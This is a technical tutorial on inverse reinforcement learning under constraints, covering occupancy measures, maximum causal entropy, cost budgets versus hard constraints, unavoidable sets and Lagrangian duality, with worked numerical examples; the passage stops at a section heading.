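# Cost budgets and hard constraints in inverse reinforcement learning

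## Markov decision processes, occupancy measures and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse approach is useful where people can perform a task more easily than they can write a reward for it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples.

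The inference becomes harder when something limits what the agent may do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with two routes to a goal. The short route passes through a particular state and earns a reward of 10, and the long route avoids that state and earns 9. The agent always takes the long route. It may dislike the state by more than the one point it would gain, or a rule may bar it from going there. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour equally well. But if the reward for the short route rose to 50, an agent with a mild dislike would take it, while an agent bound by the rule would still take the long route.

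### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of:

- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in, with a starting state or a probability distribution over starting states;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), a number for each action in each state;
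- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value.

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An environment is deterministic if every action has only one possible result, and random (or stochastic) otherwise.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

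A simple example has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always work. The agent starts in A and the discount factor is 0.8. Moving from A to B gives a reward of −2, staying in B gives 1 per step, and everything else gives 0. The best policy is to move immediately and then stay in B. Its total discounted reward is −2 + (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = −2 + 4 = 2.

### The occupancy measure

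A policy lists what the agent would do in each state. For reasoning about limits on cost it is handier to know how the agent divides its time, and the occupancy measure μ records exactly that:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. Each term is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t, with later times discounted. The factor (1 − γ) makes the measure add up to one, so μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on that state-action pair.

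Suppose that the agent in the two-state world is hesitant. In A it stays with probability 3/4 and moves with probability 1/4; once in B it never leaves. The chance that it is still in A after t steps is (3/4)ᵗ, so the share of time it spends in A is

0.2 × Σₜ (0.8 × 0.75)ᵗ = 0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

The agent spends half its time in state A, where it stays three quarters of the time and moves one quarter of the time, so μ(A, stay) = 0.375 and μ(A, move) = 0.125. It spends the other half in state B, where it always stays, so μ(B, stay) = 0.5 and μ(B, move) = 0.

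The policy can be read back by dividing each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′)

For staying in A, this gives 0.375 / 0.5 = 3/4, the correct probability. The division fails only in a state that the agent never visits, where the total is zero. For such states, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign equal probability to every action and note that this choice is arbitrary. The missing information matters for anyone trying to infer a goal or a rule, since an agent's record contains no example of what it would do in a state it never visits.

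The sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward. For the hesitant agent, this sum is 0.125 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.2 gives an expected discounted reward of 1.25, compared with 2 for the best policy. Expected discounted cost can be computed from μ in the same way, so a limit on it is a linear constraint on μ.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

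In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave the problem its classic formulation, which is to find an MDP's reward function from the rest of the MDP and optimal behaviour in it. They also named the main obstacle, degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

The simplest member of that set is the constant reward. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies earn the same total, so all of them are optimal, including the observed one. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour and is useless for prediction. Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic that prefers, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the constant reward but does not resolve a subtler ambiguity, potential shaping.

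Potential-based reward shaping adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′, where the potential φ can be any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the discounted additions are γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀), then γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁), and so on. When these are summed, everything cancels except −φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

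In the two-state world, let the potential be 0 in A and 10 in B. The table shows the original and shaped rewards, along with the hesitant agent's occupancy measure.

| State and action | Occupancy | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| A, move | 0.125 | −2 | 6 |
| B, stay | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| B, move | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weighted sums agree, as they would for any other policy that starts in A, even though the shaped reward seems to describe an agent that strongly likes moving to B but dislikes being there.

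Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved, conversely, that without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number may make some suboptimal policy look best. The observer faces even more ambiguity in one particular environment. In the two-state world, the best policy never moves out of B, so the reward for leaving B could fall to any negative number without changing the agent's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the transformations that leave optimal policies intact.

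### The maximum entropy model

All of this assumes a perfect agent. Human demonstrators make mistakes, and under the assumption of perfection a single wrong turn would rule out the true reward. Ziebart and colleagues proposed a more forgiving assumption in 2008, the maximum entropy model, in which the expert chooses better behaviour exponentially more often. For a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a finite number of steps and no discounting, it gives each possible trajectory τ the probability

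P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The inverse temperature β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 it picks trajectories at random, and as β grows it comes close to perfection.

The name comes from the derivation. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance covered or fuel burnt, and that the observer knows how much of each feature the expert collects on average. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce those averages. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most uncertain of them, which adds the fewest assumptions to the data. The solution is the exponential formula, and the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match are the weights of the reward. Gleave and Toyer also mention a game-theoretic justification, that this choice minimises the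 expected log loss when an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit.

Under this model, with β = 1 and only the two routes from the opening example available, an agent that cares only about the known reward takes the long route with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%. The probability that it does so on ten trips in a row is about two in a million. If the short route is banned, ten detours in ten trips are certain. But a hidden penalty of 3 points for the short route raises the probability of ten detours to 28%, and a penalty of 10 points raises it above 99%. Ten trips therefore cannot distinguish a ban from a large enough penalty, and more trips only increase how large the penalty must be to look like a ban.

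### Random environments and causal entropy

The formula above fails in a random environment, where the trajectory depends on chance as well as the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer show this with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach its goal by a safe path of two steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100. The obvious fix is to multiply each trajectory's exponential weight by the probability of its random transitions. With β = 1 and no discounting, the safe trajectory then has weight e, the lucky shortcut e/2, and the unlucky shortcut almost zero. After normalisation, the lucky shortcut has a probability of about one third and the disaster almost none, as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome for a reward penalty of log 2. No policy can produce these probabilities,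 because an agent that tries the shortcut meets disaster as often as it reaches the goal.

The problem is that the model maximises the entropy of whole trajectories, which is the sum of the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of the environment's responses. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. As *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) points out, the optimal distribution over paths also may not correspond to a policy, because it may not split into the given dynamics and a rule for choosing actions.

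Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the choices, each taken on the information the agent has at that moment. Bloem and Bambos extended it in 2014 to discounted problems with no final step, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). The resulting policy is

π(a | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

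with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here Q is the value of taking an action and then following the same noisy policy, V is a softened maximum of Q over the actions, and E averages over the random next state. With this averaging, the shortcut in the example is correctly valued at (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5, compared with 1 for the safe path, and the chance that the agent tries it is about one in 10²². In deterministic environments, the causal model and the 2008 model coincide.

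The causal model also settles how much of the ambiguity unlimited data could remove. Take logarithms in the formula for the policy and substitute for Q:

(1/β) log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The right-hand side is the true reward, shaped with V as the potential. An observer who knows the exact policy, β and the dynamics therefore knows the reward up to potential shaping. No further data from that environment can narrow it down, because shaping leaves this noisy policy unchanged too. The constant reward no longer explains every policy, because under it the agent would choose uniformly at random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit this identification result to Cao and colleagues (2021) and Skalse and colleagues (2022). The result holds for an agent without constraints, but it can fail when a constraint actually restricts what the agent does.

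### Three inverse problems

A constrained agent's behaviour depends on both its reward and its constraint, and what an observer can infer from that behaviour depends on which of the two the observer already knows.

Constrained inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward when the constraints are known. In the opening example, the observer knows the rule that closes the short route and wants to learn what the agent values. The detour is then weak evidence about the agent's preferences, since the agent had no choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the problem as finding the rewards for which the expert's policy is optimal among the policies that satisfy the constraints.

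Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers a constraint from an agent's behavior when the reward is known. The observer knows that the short route yields a reward of 10 and the detour 9, sees the agent take the detour on every trip, and looks for a restriction that would account for this choice. Liu and colleagues explain that ICRL methods usually take the reward as given to make the problem more tractable. Even so, several constraints can fit the same behavior. A ban on any state along the short route would produce the same detour, and further bans on states the agent had no reason to visit would not change its route.

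When the reward and the constraints are both unknown, we no longer have the figures 10 and 9 from the example and can observe only the detour. It could come from a ban, a dislike, or a reward under which the long route was better anyway. Liu and colleagues describe this joint problem as relatively unexplored and warn that ambiguities about rewards and constraints compound each other.

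## What a budget permits and what a hard constraint forbids

The standard model of an agent under restrictions is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Altman. It adds a cost function and a budget to an ordinary MDP. The cost function c(s, a) gives a cost for each action in each state, and the budget b is the largest expected discounted cost that the agent may run up. The agent's problem is to

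maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b.

In terms of the occupancy measure, the limit is Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) b. With the two routes, suppose entering the disputed state has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. A budget of zero then forbids the short route. An agent can also have several costs, each with its own budget, such as one for collisions and one for battery charge.

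### Four kinds of limit

The CMDP limits an average, which is often not what people mean by a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common formulations. The main differences between them come down to four kinds of limit:

- A limit on expected cost keeps the average over all runs within b. This is the CMDP's own limit.
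- A limit on every run keeps the total cost within b with probability 1, so a cheap run cannot make up for an expensive one.
- A limit on probability lets the total cost exceed b, but only in a fraction δ of runs. A common variant requires the agent to stay out of a set of unsafe states for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A limit on each state visited applies at every step, whatever the agent did before. A speed limit works this way.

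*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. A car that uses less than a full battery on average can still run out of charge on some trips. Its driver needs a limit on the energy used on every trip, or at least on the probability of running out.

The table compares four ways of behaving. Each violation costs 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 1. The limit on probability allows more than one violation in at most 5% of runs, and the limit on each state allows no violations.

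| Behaviour | Average cost | Expected cost | Every run | Probability | Each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 violation in every run | 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 100 violations in 1% of runs | 1 | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| 2 violations in 10% of runs | 0.2 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1,000 violations in 1% of runs | 10 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

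Under an expected budget of 1, an agent that commits one violation in every run is as acceptable as one that commits 100 violations in 1% of runs. An observer would see a violation in every run of the first agent, but would have about a 60% chance of seeing none in 50 runs of the second.

A small enough budget for expected visits to unsafe states guarantees a limit on the probability of ever entering one. That probability is at most the expected number of visits, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 visits keeps it to 5% or less. But this budget also excludes the agent with 100 violations in 1% of runs, which meets the 5% limit but averages one visit per run. Wachi and colleagues report that Ono and colleagues approximated the probability limit this way in 2015, since limits on probability are hard to handle directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes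 that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply the limit on probability but is not equivalent to it.

Averaging can hide violations even when the environment is deterministic, because it also covers different starting states. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum. Agents trained with two standard algorithms for expected limits met the budget on average, but they prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. A few of these agents' runs resembled those of an algorithm with no constraint.

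Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so roughly 152 such violations count as much as one at the start. An agent with a budget of 1 that commits no violations for the first 459 steps can commit one at every step after that, because the total discounted cost is 0.99⁴⁵⁹ / 0.01 ≈ 0.99.

### Why a zero budget forbids states outright

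A budget above zero is a soft constraint. As Liu and colleagues explain, it lets the agent enter states whose cost is far above the budget, as long as the agent rarely does so. With a budget of 1, the agent may risk a cost of 1,000 if the chance of incurring it is at most one in a thousand.

At a budget of zero this freedom disappears, as long as no cost is negative. The constraint becomes

Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) = 0.

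No term in the sum is negative, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. Therefore μ(s, a) must be zero wherever c(s, a) is positive, so the agent never takes that action in that state. The state-action pairs with positive cost form the forbidden set, and the constraint is hard. Discounting no longer matters, since even a tiny weight on a violation makes the sum positive. The size of a positive cost doesn't matter either, so a state that costs 0.01 is forbidden as strictly as one that costs 1,000. The four kinds of limit also become equivalent if the limit on probability allows no exceptions, since an average of zero means a cost of zero in every run and at every step.

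This argument fails if costs can be negative. Suppose a forbidden state costs 1 and the next state on the road costs −1. Without discounting, the agent can drive through both for a total cost of zero. It could also enter the forbidden state in half its runs and incur only the −1 in the other half, for an average of zero. A budget of zero then only requires negative costs to offset the positive ones, so it doesn't keep the agent out of the forbidden state.

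In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) use a zero budget to define the hard constraints that they infer from expert behaviour. Their claim that a zero budget forbids every state-action pair with a non-zero cost holds only if costs cannot be negative, but their general definition allows any real number. The costs in their algorithm are never negative, because they come from a neural network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. These outputs never reach exactly zero, though, so a zero budget would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues therefore use a very small positive budget, which makes the constraint on their agent during training, strictly speaking, soft.

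### From forbidden states to unavoidable ones

A ban on some states usually closes others too. A driver who must not hit a wall must also not be one metre from it at high speed. The unavoidable set contains the forbidden states and every state from which no policy can be sure of staying out of them. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, it takes four steps to find:

1. Remove every forbidden action, and put the forbidden states in the unavoidable set.
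2. Remove every action that has any chance of leading into the unavoidable set.
3. Add to the set every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance from the wall in metres and its speed, from 0 to 3 metres per step. At each step the driver lowers the speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one, within that range. The car then moves forward at the new speed for one step. Only hitting the wall is forbidden.

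On the first pass, three states lose all their actions. At speed 2 and a distance of 1 metre, the driver can brake to speed 1, but the car still moves 1 metre and hits the wall. At speed 3, the car moves 2 metres even if the driver brakes, so it hits the wall from a distance of 1 or 2 metres. On the second pass, the state with speed 3 and a distance of 3 metres also loses all its actions. Braking there leads to speed 2 at 1 metre, which is already in the unavoidable set, and keeping the speed hits the wall. The third pass adds no states. At speed 3 and 4 metres, the driver can brake at every step and stop 1 metre short of the wall.

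The result is correct for two reasons. First, every state outside the set has an action whose possible outcomes all lie outside the set, so the agent can stay outside forever. Second, from any state inside the set, every action either breaks the rule or has some chance of leading to a state that joined the set earlier. By repeating this argument, we can trace a path of positive probability to a violation, whatever the agent does.

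Control theorists call the unavoidable set a backward reachable tube. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, describe its states as unrecoverable and call the states outside it the persistent safety set. They also describe a version for continuous states, where removing actions one by one is impossible. It uses a danger signal h(s), which is positive in forbidden states, and computes

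V(s) = min over policies of the largest h that the agent meets from s onwards.

The agent can stay safe from s if V(s) is zero or less.

A careful driver never enters any of the four states near the wall, so methods that infer constraints from behaviour tend to recover the unavoidable set, not just the wall.

### When no policy is permitted

Step 2 removes an action if it has any chance of leading to trouble, however small. In a random environment, this can leave nothing.

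Suppose a robot patrols a pier with three lanes, and the water is next to lane 1. At each step the robot can stay in its lane or move to a neighbouring one. Whatever it chooses, there is a 10% chance that it slips one lane towards the water instead. Falling in is forbidden and ends the patrol.

Every action in lane 1 has a 10% chance of ending in the water, so the first pass adds lane 1 to the unavoidable set. Every action in lane 2 has a 10% chance of leading to lane 1, so the second pass adds lane 2. The third pass adds lane 3. The whole pier is then in the unavoidable set, so no policy satisfies the hard constraint.

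Yet the danger in lane 3 is modest. If the robot always moves away from the water, or stays in lane 3 once there, it takes about 1,020 steps on average to fall in. With a cost of 1 per fall and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted cost from lane 3 is about 0.087. Any budget above that leaves the robot some choice of policy, although it is certain to fall in eventually. A limit on the probability of falling in during the first 100 steps is easier to interpret. That probability is about 9%, so a limit of 10% would be feasible and a limit of 5% would not.

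A positive budget can also be impossible to meet. Brahmanage and Kumar tested agents in a grid world where the agent didn't always make the move it intended. When they lowered the probability of the intended move far enough, no policy could meet the budget, and their solver for the exact optimum returned no solution.

### Making the remaining budget part of the state

A limit on every run raises a different difficulty, because an agent that looks only at its current state can't tell how much of that limit it has already used. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show this with a single state and two actions. Going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage, and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the run.

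Suppose that no run may have more than 3 units of damage. The best policy is to go left three times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do this, because the state doesn't record how many times it has gone left. If it goes left with any positive probability, it will sometimes do so four times in a row, so the only such policy that satisfies the limit is to go right immediately.

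If the limit of 3 applied only to the average, the agent would not need to keep count. It could go left with probability 3/4 each time, which gives 3 units of damage on average, but it would exceed 3 units in (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of its runs. Castellano and colleagues cite a theorem by Altman that policies without memory do as well as policies with memory when the limit is on an expected sum.

A limit on every run can be turned into a hard constraint by adding the remaining budget to the state. In the example, the state then includes the number of left moves remaining, from 3 down to 0, and each left move lowers this number by one. The limit on the whole run becomes a single rule that the agent must never move left when the number is 0. The resulting MDP is larger, but the procedure for finding the unavoidable set applies unchanged.

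Castellano and colleagues also show how to find the smallest budget k(s, a) that makes an action safe:

k(s, a) = max over s′ of [d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

Here s′ ranges over every state the action may lead to, and d is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The formula uses the worst outcome at each step and the best choice of action afterwards. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives k. An action is permitted exactly when the remaining budget is at least k(s, a). When the budget is zero, the states where every action has k above zero make up the unavoidable set. On the pier, k is 1 in every lane, because the robot can fall in only once.

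With discounting, the remaining budget z starts at b and changes at each step according to

z′ = (z − c(s, a)) / γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of costs at the next step, which count for less than costs now. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a starting budget of 1, an agent that incurs no cost for 500 steps has a remaining budget of about 152.

This method also relies on costs never being negative. Sootla and colleagues note that accumulated cost then never decreases, so an agent that exceeds its budget stays over it. If costs could be negative, a rule that the remaining budget must never fall below zero would exclude runs that exceed the budget partway through but finish within it.

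Sootla and colleagues built their 2022 method, Sauté RL, on this idea. It adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes and replaces the normal reward with a large penalty once that budget is negative. If the penalty is infinite, any optimal policy that avoids it is also optimal for the problem in which every run must stay within the budget. An implementation has to use a finite penalty, and they proved that, under mild conditions, the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as the penalty grows. The method changes only the environment, so it works with many existing learning algorithms.

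In tests on a simulated pendulum, three algorithms modified in this way stayed within the budget in every evaluated run, while standard methods for limiting expected cost exceeded it in some runs. In Safety Gym, a harder set of simulated robot tasks, a few runs of the modified agents also broke the limit, so the guarantee did not fully hold under approximate learning. Very large penalties led to more violations in the double pendulum task, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The method does not prevent violations during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses that stricter requirement, which matters in uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

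### Budget-conditioned reachability

Brahmanage and Kumar use the remaining budget to handle the CMDP's original limit on expected cost. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, learns from a fixed set of recorded data, so the agent does not need to experiment in the real world.

The method first ignores the reward and estimates Q_c(s, a), the lowest expected discounted cost that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. The state's value, V_c(s), is the lowest Q_c among its actions. An action is permitted if Q_c(s, a) is no more than the remaining budget z. The agent then learns to maximise reward using only permitted actions. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, in a deterministic environment where each cost is subtracted from the budget in the usual way, a deterministic policy obeys this rule if and only if it satisfies the CMDP's limit.

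Subtracting each cost from the budget fails when the environment is random. Suppose, without discounting, that an agent has an expected-cost budget of 1 and considers an action that costs nothing. Half the time the action leads to a clear road, where the agent can finish at no further cost. The other half it leads to a blocked road, where the cheapest way out costs 2. The lowest expected cost is therefore 1, so the action is permitted. Because the action costs nothing, the remaining budget is still 1 on either road. On the blocked road, no action is within that budget. On the clear road, the agent may incur a further cost of 1, but this would bring the average cost across the two roads to at least 1.5, which exceeds the original budget.

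Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget according to where the agent lands:

z′ = V_c(s′) + (z − Q_c(s, a)) / γ

In the example, the agent gets a budget of 0 on the clear road and 2 on the blocked road, which average to 1. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, if the original budget is feasible, this update always leaves at least one permitted action and keeps the expected cost within the original budget. A single run can still exceed that budget, as it does on the blocked road.

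The update is stricter than the CMDP requires. If the agent in the example starts with a budget of 2, the update gives it 1 on the clear road and 3 on the blocked road. A policy that costs 2 on both roads would satisfy the original limit, but the method excludes it. In Brahmanage and Kumar's grid world, the agent still matched the exact optimum when moves always worked, and it earned slightly less reward when they sometimes failed.

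The method was also tested on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks, against four other methods that can adapt to different budgets. Its average cost was within budget on all 38 tasks, and it earned the highest reward among the methods within budget on 16 of them. Its lead over the best of the other methods within budget was small in two groups of robot tasks, with average normalised rewards of 0.38 against 0.36 and 0.58 against 0.57, and larger in the driving tasks, at 0.69 against 0.42. An average within budget can still include large violations. In one robot task the average cost was 0.79 times the budget, with a spread of ±2.10, so some individual results were far over budget.

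The last test used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent steered a simulated ship among recorded traffic, with a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. Its rate of such close encounters was 26% (±3 points), compared with 30% for the human captains in the same data. It reached its destination in 88% of runs. Three rival methods had lower encounter rates of 11%, 17% and 23%, but reached the destination in only 0%, 23% and 73% of runs, respectively.

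## How constraints change the policies and occupancy measures an agent can have

Budget-conditioned reachability checks one action at a time against the remaining budget. Considering all of an agent's policies at once makes it easier to see everything the agent could do under constraints. Each policy has an occupancy measure, and together these measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A budget removes the measures whose expected cost exceeds it. A ban leaves only the measures that give zero weight to whatever is banned, and these form one side of the polytope.

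### The linear program

An occupancy measure has to agree with the dynamics, so the time that the agent spends in a state must equal the time that flows into it. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ν(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

where ν(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the last sum runs over all states s and actions a. The first term on the right comes from starting in s′ and the second from arriving there later. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 1994 result by Puterman that the non-negative solutions of these flow equations are exactly the occupancy measures that policies can produce. The CMDP then becomes

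maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to the flow equations, μ(s, a) ≥ 0, and Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) b.

The objective and all the constraints are linear in μ, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The same problem is not convex when written in terms of the policy, because the probability of reaching a state depends on products of the action probabilities along the way.

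The flow equations also explain why memory doesn't help when the limit is on expected cost. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the argument. An agent's occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations even if its policy uses memory. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a policy without memory, and the original occupancy measure is the only solution to the flow equations for that policy. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected cost.

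### What a budget and a ban cut away

In the two-state world from the first section, the occupancy measure has four entries and there are two flow equations, so the possible measures form a flat, two-dimensional shape. It is a triangle with these corners:

| Policy | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move, then stay in B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
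| Move at every step | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 | −5.56 |

With more states, the shape is a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in more dimensions. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) explains that the polytope's corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an unconstrained agent never needs to randomise.

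Suppose that staying in B costs 1 per step and the budget is 2.5. Moving at once and then staying in B costs 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4, which exceeds the budget. In terms of the occupancy measure, the agent may spend at most 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 of its time staying in B. This condition defines a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary cuts off the corner with the best policy and creates two new corners where it crosses the triangle's sides. The remaining part of the triangle is the feasible set.

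The best point within the budget is the new corner, which lies 62.5% of the way along the side from "stay in A" to "move, then stay in B". Its four entries are 0.375, 0.125, 0.5 and 0. This is the occupancy measure of the hesitant agent from the first section, which moves out of A with probability 1/4 at each step. Its reward of 1.25 is well below the 2 that the best policy earns without a budget, but no policy can do better under this one.

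If a hard constraint instead forbids staying in B, μ(B, stay) must be zero, and the agent's occupancy measure must lie on the side of the triangle between "stay in A" and "move at every step". In a larger polytope, setting an entry to zero gives a face, which may be a side, an edge or a single corner. The corners of a face are also corners of the whole polytope, so one of the deterministic policies on the face is always optimal, and a hard constraint never forces an agent to randomise.

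The flow equations also extend the ban to the unavoidable set automatically. From any state in that set, every policy has some chance of reaching a violation, so a policy that spends time there also gives some forbidden pair positive occupancy. Every occupancy measure on the face is therefore zero throughout the unavoidable set. If the agent starts in that set, as the robot on the pier does, the face is empty.

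### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Under the budget of 2.5, the only sensible deterministic policy without memory is to stay in A forever, which earns a reward of 0. A deterministic agent that counts steps could wait in A for three steps and then move, for a cost of 2.05 and a reward of 1.02. Both earn less than the 1.25 that the hesitant agent gets by randomising in a single state.

The number of budgets limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomize. If an agent with k budgets visits n states, its occupancy measure satisfies n flow equations and at most k budget constraints that hold with equality. At a corner of a set defined by linear constraints, the number of positive entries can't exceed the number of equations, here at most n + k. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, for the action taken there, which leaves at most k for extra actions. The hesitant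 agent visits two states under one budget and has three positive entries. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) that the same limit holds for a countably infinite number of states.

An agent can also randomise just once, at the start. With probability 0.625 it moves immediately and stays in B, and otherwise it stays in A forever. This agent has the same occupancy measure as the hesitant one, and therefore the same expected reward and cost. But it never leaves A in 37.5% of its runs, whereas the hesitant agent always leaves eventually. Denardo and colleagues show that an agent with k budgets never needs to mix more than k + 1 deterministic policies, and that these can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

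Some designers would rather avoid randomness, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that a random decision is hard to account for. But checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The proof uses the problem of finding a tour that visits each of N towns exactly once. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home town, and an upper and a lower constraint together fix its total discounted reward at 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic agent can earn exactly that total only by coming home every N steps, which requires following such a tour.

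Constraints also make the best policy depend on how likely the agent is to start in each state. An unconstrained agent has a policy that is best from every starting state. In an example from the same post, only the first step counts, and the expected cost may not exceed zero. An agent that starts on the left can stay, with no reward or cost, or go right for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that starts on the right gets a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If the chance of starting on the left is one half, the agent can go right every time it starts there. If the chance is three quarters, it can go right only a third of the time, and if it always starts on the left, it can never go right.

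### The price of the constraint

A fee for each unit of cost can take the place of the budget. The Lagrangian adds to the reward a fee λ ≥ 0 on any cost over the budget, and a refund at the same rate for any budget left unspent:

L(μ, λ) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) + λ [(1 − γ) b − Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a)]

= Σ μ(s, a) [r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)] + λ (1 − γ) b

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so for a fixed λ, maximising L over all occupancy measures is equivalent to solving an MDP with reward r − λc and no budget.

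The maximum of L is never below the constrained optimum, because L adds a term of zero or more to the return of every policy within the budget. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound, and the optimal multiplier is the λ that gives the lowest one. For a linear program, the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum.

In the two-state world with a budget of 2.5, we can calculate by hand which λ gives the lowest bound. Total discounted reward minus λ times the cost is 2 − 4λ for moving and then staying in B, and 0 for staying in A. Moving is better when λ is below 0.5, so the bound there is 2 − 4λ + 2.5λ = 2 − 1.5λ. When λ is above 0.5, staying in A is better and the bound is 2.5λ. The lowest bound is therefore 1.25, at λ = 0.5, which matches the hesitant agent's reward.

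The shadow price of the budget is how much the best achievable reward rises with one more unit of budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 3.5 raises that reward from 1.25 to 1.75. Beyond a budget of 4, more budget doesn't raise the reward, so the shadow price is zero.

The search for the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. In the form given in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the unknowns are the multipliers λ and one value for each state. The starting distribution and the budgets appear only in the objective, while the rewards, costs and transitions appear in the constraints. A change to any of these can change λ, so λ depends on the agent's situation and can't be read as a fixed trait of the agent.

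### Why the right price may not give the right policy

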